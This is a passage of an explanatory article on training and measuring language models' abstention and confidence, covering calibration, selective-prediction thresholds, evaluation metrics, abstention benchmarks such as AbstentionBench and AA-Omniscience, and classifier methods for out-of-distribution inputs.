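# Training language models to be less confident where they should abstain

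## What does it mean to withhold confidence, and when should a model do it?

A language model normally answers any question it is given, whether or not it has good grounds for the answer. It may lack good grounds because the question rests on a mistake, the text is unlike anything in its training data, or it never learned the fact. Abstention means giving no answer in such cases. A model can abstain by writing "I don't know", or its answer can be blocked when its confidence falls below a threshold. Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. Ordinary training often leaves confidence high where it should be low, so a threshold can fail to block answers that should be withheld. Researchers have developed several ways of training models to lower their confidence in these cases.

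*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the problem. The researchers trained BERT Large, a Google text model then in wide use, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that includes questions the paragraphs don't answer. One paragraph describes how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. When asked "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?", the model answered "San Mateo" with probability 0.98. When the researchers replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the model still answered "San Mateo", with probability 0.99.

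The model could have abstained, since SQuAD 2.0 has a "NoAnswer" label that tens of thousands of its training questions carry. The Oppenheimer question is unusual because a search program found it by trying substitutes until the probability of the old answer went up, but such searches often succeeded. Swapping names worked on more than half of the questions that the model had answered, and swapping other words worked on as many as 95%. Some of those swaps produced nonsense or a paraphrase. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 84% of the name swaps and 51% of the word swaps were fair questions that called for a different response.

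### Where the probabilities come from

A classifier picks from a fixed list of options, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. Its last layer gives each option a raw score, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Softmax turns logits of 4, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The simplest measure of confidence is the largest probability, which *The Art of Abstention* (Xin, Tang and colleagues, 2021) calls the softmax response. But softmax uses only the gaps between logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same three probabilities. A classifier can therefore score every option poorly, as it might when the input is about something else entirely, and still give the least bad one a probability of 0.936. BERT worked the same way in the Fort Caroline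 case, where its options were stretches of the paragraph and "NoAnswer".

A generative model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is in effect a classifier that runs repeatedly. At each step, softmax gives a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*), so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. But this is the probability of one particular wording. "San Mateo" and "It became San Mateo" split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even if the model puts nearly all its probability on the same fact. People therefore often measure a generative model's confidence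 in other ways, such as having it write out a number (verbalised confidence) or taking the share of repeated attempts that agree.

Each layer between a model's input and its logits turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. Hidden states can hold information that never reaches the output text. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) ran each question through a model once, without generating any text, and stored the hidden states from all layers. It then trained a probe, a small classifier, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

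The weights are the numbers inside the layers that determine what each layer does with its input. Training adjusts them step by step using gradients, which give the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the hidden states and probabilities as well as the weights. Today's chatbots go through several rounds of fine-tuning, typically on example answers, then on human preferences between answers, and more recently on rewards for answers that a program can check. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window has access to none of this, which considerably limits the available methods.

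### Inputs that call for abstention

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query". It treats abstention as a matter of degree, so a reply that declines but then offers a guess counts as partial abstention. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also count a reply as abstention if it corrects a mistaken assumption and answers the corrected question, whereas *Know Your Limits* classes reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions. A threshold can enforce only the narrow sense of abstention, which is giving no answer at all.

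*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest classification of cases where a model should abstain. It draws on datasets, chosen from a shortlist of 82, in which abstention is sometimes the right response. Some of its questions have no right answer. Either nobody knows the answer and more detail would not help, or the question assumes something false, like "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", an example from the grading instructions just mentioned. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also belong here, at least when the model may use only the paragraph provided. To build that dataset, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, paid crowdworkers to write questions that a paragraph could not answer but for which it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale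 hunting without naming it, and a question asks for the name. The plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which appears a few words later. For both people and models, roughly half of the wrong answers to such questions exactly matched the plausible one in the paragraph.

Ambiguous questions, by contrast, have too many possible answers. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" Anyone could calculate the dose from the dog's weight, but the question doesn't give it. In other cases the question includes all the facts but the asker's intention is unclear, or the answer depends on personal opinion. Kirichenko and colleagues describe their categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The Oppenheimer question, for example, could be classed as a false premise or as a passage that lacks the needed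 detail, though the choice hardly matters for a threshold.

Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source or topic than the training data. Work on classifiers has long separated these from ambiguous inputs. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), for example, distinguishes novelty rejection from ambiguity rejection. A novel input can still have a right answer. Neither label of a film-review classifier fits a tax form, but the classifier may do well on a book review. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which any attentive person can answer but which is perhaps rare enough in training text to trip some models. Abstaining on novel inputs is thus a precaution that throws away some good answers. Stale questions, whose answers have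 changed since the model's training, are a related case, though their wording is familiar.

The last category is valid questions that the model gets wrong. In May 2025 the same researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers offer a statistical explanation. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model that has just finished its initial training on raw text to invent at least a fifth of birthdays, because no pattern links a name to a date. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears so often.

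This last group differs from the others because which answerable questions to decline depends on the model. A person can check whether a question has a false premise or lacks a detail, and can compare it with a training set, without running the model. Xin and colleagues make a similar distinction between questions that even humans cannot answer and cases where the uncertainty is the model's own. One set of labelled unanswerable questions can therefore be used to train many models, while a list of likely errors requires running the particular model and goes out of date when further training changes which questions the model answers correctly.

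Success with one kind of input also doesn't carry over reliably to another. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and 2025, abstention was near perfect on a set of questions to which nobody knows the answer and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that, for every kind of input, a model that should have abstained has answered a different question from the one the user asked. This explanation fits the Oppenheimer case very well, since "San Mateo" is the answer to the question before the swap. It fits the birthday case less well, because it is hard to say what the other question would be.

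Chatbots also decline requests because an answer would do harm or break a policy, which is a separate reason from low confidence. A model might give a correct poison recipe with 0.99 confidence. Confidence measures the chance of being correct, so it can't distinguish a harmful correct answer from a harmless one. In their formal scheme, Wen and colleagues separately score the answerability of the query, the model's confidence in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values. The model abstains fully if any of these scores is zero.

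They argue that answerability is also hard to express as confidence, but this objection is weaker. If a question has no right answer, the chance that a given answer is right is zero, so an accurate confidence would be near zero. (This reasoning fits questions of taste badly, since many answers to them are acceptable.) Getting the confidence that low is still difficult in practice.

### Calibration and selective prediction

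A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 0.8, about 80% should be correct, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a good forecaster announces an 80% chance. In symbols, for every value α that the confidence takes,

P(answer is right | confidence = α) = α.

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence exceeds a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

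Calibration depends on the level of a model's confidence scores, while selective prediction depends on their order, which is also what AUROC measures. Suppose a model gets seven of ten questions right and reports 0.7 on all ten. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective prediction, because every threshold accepts either all of its answers or none. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the same point in *Calibrated Selective Classification* about a predictor that returns the overall average for every input. Now suppose a second model reports 0.99 on its seven right answers and 0.95 on its three wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, since every answer it gives at 0.95 is wrong, but a threshold of 0.97 removes every error and keeps every right answer.

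Improving a model's calibration may therefore leave its ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged. The most common way to fix calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same constant before the softmax, making the model less confident (or more) on every input. Xin and colleagues point out that this does not change how inputs rank by confidence, though that is strictly true only when there are two options. With three or more, some pairs of inputs can swap places. In either case, temperature scaling cannot identify the unanswerable questions and lower confidence only on those.

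A model's level of confidence still matters to anyone who reads the number. Fisch and colleagues imagine a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably right, but a doctor who saw only that prediction would miss a risk that ought to change the patient's care. Good calibration also may not last through later training. The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on raw text and less so after reinforcement learning. The initial training rewards accurate probabilities for text, while later stages reward other things.

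### The threshold

How high the threshold should be depends on how harmful an error would be. C.-K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, gave the optimal rule in 1957 and returned to it in 1970. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits these papers with starting the formal study of the subject.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

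p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

| Loss for a wrong answer (λ) | Threshold λ/(1+λ) | Expected score for answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is therefore worth giving when an error loses 1 or 3 points, and worth withholding when it loses 9. At each threshold, answering breaks even on average. At 0.75, for example, three right answers offset one wrong one. With λ = 0, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to guess every time. Kalai and colleagues observe that most popular tests for language models score this way, and so reward guessing.

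Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a smaller loss c to abstaining, and it answers only when the highest probability exceeds 1 − c. This is the same rule on a different scale, with c = 1/(1 + λ). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that when c = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 4 and a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A training method can therefore succeed without estimating probabilities exactly, provided it puts them on the correct side of the threshold, at least if the user's λ is fixed. A user who wants to vary λ freely needs accurate probabilities over the whole range. When nobody can assign a loss to errors, one can instead set a maximum acceptable risk and answer as many inputs as that limit allows, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains.

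All of this assumes that p is the true probability of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that knowing p exactly is impossible in practice. A real system uses the model's confidence instead, so errors in that confidence carry over into the rule's decisions. In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions and stated in the prompt how much credit an abstention would earn. At the settings equivalent to λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. A negative score at λ = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the stated scoring made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

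The failure is worse on inputs that have no right answer. On the Oppenheimer question with λ = 9, the model's confidence of 0.99 exceeds the threshold of 0.9, and the expected score is 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.90. The true chance of being right is zero, so the actual score is −9. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because a threshold that blocks this answer would also block the correct answer to the real question about Fort Caroline, which had a confidence of 0.98. Any rescaling that keeps the two confidences in the same order has the same defect.

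So part of what training has to do is make the model less confident on the unanswerable question than on the answerable one, and lowering its confidence everywhere will not do that. The BERT experiments provide some evidence that training can shift this order. Welbl and colleagues ran the same name-swapping search against a model trained on the older SQuAD 1.1, which contains no unanswerable questions, and the search succeeded on 70% of the questions. Against the model trained on SQuAD 2.0, with the same search budget, it succeeded on 34%. The comparison is a little unfair to the older model, which had no "NoAnswer" option, and 34% is still a lot.

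## How is it measured whether confidence is low in the right places?

Checking whether training has lowered a model's confidence on the right inputs requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. Several metrics combine these scores and judgments, and a method can look good on one metric and useless on another.

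Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five of its answers are correct, with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Two are wrong answers to answerable questions, with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60. The other three questions have no answer, but the model answers them anyway, with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. If the model gives only answers with confidence of at least 0.75, it gives eight of the ten, and three of those eight are wrong, so coverage is 80% and risk is 37.5%.

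A targeted method makes this model less confident on only the three unanswerable questions, lowering its confidence to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. A blanket method multiplies all ten confidences by 0.8.

| | Original | Targeted | Blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (50% of answers are right) | 0.815 | 0.675 | 0.652 |
| Expected calibration error, five bins | 0.315 | 0.295 | 0.152 |
| Brier score | 0.295 | 0.131 | 0.228 |
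| AUROC | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.269 | 0.177 | 0.269 |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Coverage at threshold 0.75 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Risk at threshold 0.75 | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Abstention precision at threshold 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 33% |
| Abstention recall at threshold 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the targeted scores, the threshold blocks the answers to all three unanswerable questions and still passes every correct answer. With the blanket scores, it passes only one answer. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 lets through the same eight answers as at the start, including the same three errors. The blanket method therefore does not improve abstention, even though it scores much better than the targeted method on expected calibration error.

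### Metrics for the level of confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight equal to its share of all N answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

With bins 0.2 wide, seven of the original answers fall between 0.8 and 1. Their confidence averages 0.871 and 71.4% of them are right, a gap of 0.157. The other three fall between 0.6 and 0.8. Their confidence averages 0.683 and all of them are wrong, so the gap is 0.683. Weighting the gaps by 7/10 and 3/10 gives 0.110 + 0.205 = 0.315.

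The targeted method barely reduces the ECE. The model's confidence on the unanswerable questions is still 0.30 to 0.40, when it should be zero, and the model now looks underconfident on the five correct answers, which are alone in the top bin. The blanket method halves the ECE only because the model was overconfident on average.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found something similar when comparing three kinds of confidence in small open models of the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 test questions, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.037, about half the 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models got only 28% of the questions right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, their calibrated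 verbalised confidence never rose above 0.50. Confidence scores that cluster near the overall accuracy keep ECE low, but a threshold on them can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes the same risk in a benchmark of long scientific answers, so it shows the full calibration plots beside every ECE.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. When Ghosh and colleagues used ten bins instead of fifteen, the ECE of a probe on hidden states fell from 0.050 to 0.034, which nearly closed its gap with verbalised confidence. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) puts an equal number of answers into each of twelve bins. This avoids nearly empty bins but makes the ECE hard to compare with one computed from bins of equal width.

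The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidenceᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

A confident error adds a lot to this average. The unanswerable question contributes 0.81 when the model's confidence is 0.90, and 0.16 when it is 0.40. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, but that this does not minimise the Brier score. In the example, the Brier score correctly ranks the targeted method first.

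The Brier score combines calibration error with resolution, though. Ghosh and colleagues separate them with a formula from weather forecasting, in which the score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each level of confidence differs from overall accuracy, so it is zero for a model that always reports the same number. In their data, a model that always reported 0.28 would have a Brier score of 0.202. Verbalised confidence reached 0.171 and sampling agreement 0.147. A lower Brier score can come from better calibration, better resolution or both. The blanket method, for example, lowers the score from 0.295 to 0.228 through better calibration alone.

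All of these metrics also depend on how the tester obtained the confidence. When Ghosh and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. They also let the models skip the same questions, with 1 point for a right answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and nothing for skipping. Under this scoring, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds. Yet the models skipped 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

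### Metrics for the order of confidence

AUROC compares each correct answer with each answer that should have been withheld. The example has five of each, which makes 25 pairs. With the original scores, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 20 pairs, and three pairs are ties that count half, so AUROC is 21.5/25 = 0.86. Multiplying every score by 0.8 changes none of these comparisons, so AUROC can't show whether the scores are accurate as probabilities.

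AUROC also depends heavily on which questions are in the test. If the tester leaves out the three unanswerable questions, every correct answer outranks both remaining errors and the original AUROC is 1. If the unanswerable questions are the only errors counted, it is 0.77. Many papers calculate AUROC only on questions that have answers, and a high value there is poor evidence that a model will recognise a question that has none.

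The risk-coverage curve shows the risk and coverage a user would get at each threshold. The tester draws it by starting with a very high threshold and lowering it step by step. In the original example, risk is 0% at 10% coverage, 25% at 40%, 37.5% at 80% and 50% when the model answers everything. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) summarises the curve by the area under it, which is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

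The area depends on both how well confidence ranks the answers and how accurate the model is. The targeted scores rank the ten answers perfectly and still have an area of 0.177, because half of the answers are wrong and have to be included at high coverage. Varshney and colleagues trained BERT on the first version of SQuAD and used its softmax response as confidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, the area was 6.7 on SQuAD questions and averaged 46.7 on question sets from other sources. Part of that increase presumably comes from more wrong answers rather than a worse ranking.

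*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) identifies another defect, which is that a few very confident errors can dominate the area. The reason is that risk divides the errors by the number of answers given, and at low coverage that number is tiny. With ten answers, moving an error from first place to second reduces the area by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth reduces it by only 0.011. The paper proposes dividing by all inputs instead. The area under the resulting curve, known as AUGRC, has a simple formula:

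AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

In the example, this is 0.16 for the original and blanket scores and 0.125 for the targeted ones. The formula also shows that the value depends on accuracy, since its second term stays the same however well the model ranks its answers.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy is the largest share of inputs the model can answer while keeping, say, 90% of its answers right. It suits someone who will use the system at one setting and may care little about an average over all settings. With the original scores, coverage is 10%, because the next three answers all score 0.90 and one of them is to an unanswerable question. With the targeted scores, it is 50%. The result can change a lot with the chosen accuracy. At 80%, coverage is 50% with the original scores and 60% with the targeted ones, so the targeted method looks like a minor improvement.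 The tester also uses the right answers to find the threshold, and the same threshold may give a different accuracy on new inputs.

### Counting abstentions

A chatbot that replies "I don't know" often gives no numerical confidence score, so testers count replies instead. Abstention recall is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstained. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were on such questions.

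Recall alone is easy to satisfy, because a model that never answers scores 100%. In the example, the blanket method has perfect recall at a threshold of 0.75, but it withholds nine of the ten answers, four of them correct. Precision penalizes withholding answers to answerable questions, even when the model would have got them wrong. The targeted method withholds five answers, all of which would have been wrong, but its precision is only 60% because two of the five questions are answerable.

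Papers also define recall differently. Wen and colleagues include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, because they think the model should have abstained there too. Kirichenko and colleagues count only questions labelled for abstention. If the threshold for the targeted scores drops to 0.50, the model abstains on all three unanswerable questions but gives both of its wrong answers. Its recall is then 100% by Kirichenko and colleagues' definition and 60% by Wen and colleagues'. Wen and colleagues list a separate rate for over-abstention, the share of answerable questions that the model declined. Each of these measures describes only one threshold, so a fair comparison of two methods also has to hold coverage equal.

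### From SQuAD 2.0 to AbstentionBench

Early test sets only divided questions into answerable and unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0, a question was answerable if the accompanying paragraph contained the answer, so a model could do well by checking whether the text supported one. SelfAware (Yin et al., 2023) dropped the paragraph and mixed questions with known answers and questions that nobody can answer. Kirichenko and colleagues left it out of AbstentionBench because it doesn't label why a question is unanswerable.

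AbstentionBench (2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones that show whether a model abstains too often. Its 20 datasets, which include SQuAD 2.0, cover six situations: unknown answers, false premises, stale information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in existing problems. A school word problem might become just "How much does she earn per week?" They also kept the full version of each problem to test whether a model can solve it.

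The table gives averages over all the datasets for six of the 20 models. s1.1 is a version of Qwen2.5 32B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 Distill is a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Model | Accuracy when it should answer | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
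| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In both pairs, reasoning training raised accuracy but cut recall by an average of 24 percentage points. Recall also fell on the mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training should help most. The models often invented the missing facts. Their reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, but they still gave a definite answer. Model size made almost no difference to recall, which was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. On most datasets precision was close to 1, so these models rarely declined questions they should have answered.

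Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a claim about reasoning in general, and o1, a reasoning model itself, did about as well as GPT-4o. A larger comparison from September 2026 also supports the claim. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares reasoning models from six families with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reasoning models were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered, than the instruction-tuned models were. The instruction-tuned models' advantage came from four of the six pairs, so the effect isn't universal.

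AbstentionBench consists entirely of public data, which developers can train on, deliberately or by accident. Kirichenko and colleagues note that Tülu, one of the model families they tested, was trained on a different portion of one of the benchmark's datasets.

### How a program recognises an abstention

Tens of thousands of replies are too many to read by hand, so testers automate the search for abstentions. Some early tests searched for phrases such as "I don't know", and SelfAware measured how similar a reply was to typical sentences expressing uncertainty. Both approaches can miss an abstention in unexpected words, such as "Leopards don't have wings" in reply to a question that assumes they do. Most testers now give the question and the reply to another language model, the judge, with instructions on what counts as abstaining.

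AbstentionBench uses Llama 3.1 8B to judge, yes or no, whether a reply properly abstains. The judge's prompt defines proper abstention separately for each kind of question. If the question is ambiguous, for example, a reply that covers every reading counts as abstention, while a single answer without a caveat doesn't. The prompt also includes the dataset's label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be unreliable. Including the label is questionable because it could bias the judge toward "yes" on the questions where a "yes" raises recall. The prompt is still in use, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces it, including the label.

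Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies by hand and held back half of them for a final check, on which the judge, a small Llama model, was right 88% of the time. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time but made different errors. It found 77% of the true abstentions, against 83% for the Llama model, and mistook fewer other replies for abstentions. Changing the judge can therefore change a model's measured recall by several points even when the model stays the same.

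When judges err, they usually count a reply as an abstention when it isn't one. In a check of 100 replies, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that an automatic detector counted 43 abstentions where most human readers counted 33. Most of the replies it wrongly counted discussed the lack of information at length and then gave a definite answer. Others were valid answers such as "No" or "Neither". The detector misclassified 13 of the 67 replies that were not abstentions (19%), so a model that never abstained could appear to do so on nearly a fifth of questions. Training that only makes a model hedge more could therefore raise its score on such a test.

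*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) also found agreement on 84 of 100 replies, and 10 of the 16 errors were false alarms. The paper accepts this bias because, it argues, the bias favours no particular model. That is reasonable only if the models hedge about equally often. Agreement was higher in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take. After the instructions were revised, the judge disagreed with the majority of three human readers on 4 of 200 replies, all of them false alarms.

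A judge's false alarms and misses can also cancel out. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), the judge's labels matched people's labels on 89% of replies. The judge sometimes labeled direct answers as abstentions, and it missed replies that rejected a false premise without explanation. It still measured an overall abstention rate of 44%, close to the 46% that people found. With errors this large, a difference of two or three points between models means little. The 24-point drop after reasoning training is probably too large for judge error to explain.

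### AA-Omniscience and the newest scores

AbstentionBench mostly tests whether a model notices a defect in the question. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), built for the testing company Artificial Analysis, instead tests whether a model abstains when the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models get no search tools and are told in the prompt to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then labels each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

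The main score is the number of correct replies minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers score zero. Because a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%. Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of incorrect replies among all replies that were not fully correct.

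At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to nearly half of all questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth.

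Scores have since risen much higher. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The October 2026 revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions don't explain the rise.

Most of the gain seems to come from knowing more rather than abstaining better. A score of 67 with 79% correct means that about 12% of Fable 5.2's replies were wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it failed to get fully right. For Claude 4.1 Opus at launch, the share was just under half. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ and the questions left in the new version are harder, but it gives no sign that the leading Claude model has become more willing to decline when it doesn't know.

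Some other models decline to answer far more readily. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. The top three scores all belong to Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon can have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. Which behaviour is better depends on how serious an error is. A hypothetical model with 60% correct answers and a hallucination rate of 4% would answer 1.6% of the questions wrongly and score about 58 under the benchmark's rule, well behind Fable 5.2. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, the hypothetical model would score 55 and Fable 5.2 would score 43.

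A low hallucination rate is not an achievement in itself, because a small model can reach one by declining nearly every question. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so even an excellent result there doesn't show how a model would handle the Oppenheimer question.

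Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All of them gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. OpenAI included calibration in its 2023 report on GPT-4, but later releases left it out. The researchers call their review illustrative and say it may have missed isolated cases. It covered only calibration, so a model card could still list how often a model answered wrongly or declined to answer. But those counts describe the model at one setting, and a user who wants to choose a confidence threshold for answering needs the model's confidence in each answer.

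## How can a text classifier be trained to be unsure about inputs it should not judge?

A classifier learns from labelled examples. For each one, the training program computes a loss, usually −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the right label, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The loss is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 3.0 when p is 0.05, so training penalizes misplaced confidence, but only on inputs in the training set. A film-review classifier's training set contains no tax forms, so the classifier's confidence on a tax form can take any value without affecting the loss.

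That confidence is a by-product of what the classifier learned about reviews. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. If a picture of an aeroplane contains a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence. Softmax adds to the problem because, with K labels, the top one always gets a probability of at least 1/K, which is 0.5 for two labels and 0.05 for twenty.

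A more accurate classifier can also be more overconfident. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, compared BERT with an older convolutional network on 15 of the topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. BERT was more accurate (87.4% against 83.9%) but had a higher expected calibration error (9.5% against 4.0%). It was also overconfident about posts from five topics it had never seen. The researchers attribute this to BERT's size, since a model with so many weights can easily overfit a small labelled dataset.

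Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed methods that train the classifier on additional inputs it should not classify confidently, and reward it for spreading its probability evenly across the classes for those inputs. The methods differ mainly in where the additional inputs come from.

### Deleting words until the question makes no sense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words from texts to make inputs that a model should not judge. They measured a word's importance by how much removing it would lower the probability of the model's answer, which they estimated from the gradient to save time. They then repeatedly deleted the least important word, remeasuring after each deletion, for as long as the answer stayed the same, and tried several orders of deletion in parallel to find the shortest text that kept that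 answer.

They tried this on three tasks, with models that predate BERT. On the first version of SQuAD, the program shortened the question and left the paragraph alone. On SNLI, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, the program shortened the second sentence. On VQA, it shortened questions about images. The shortened text averaged 2.3 words for SQuAD, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for VQA. The models' confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

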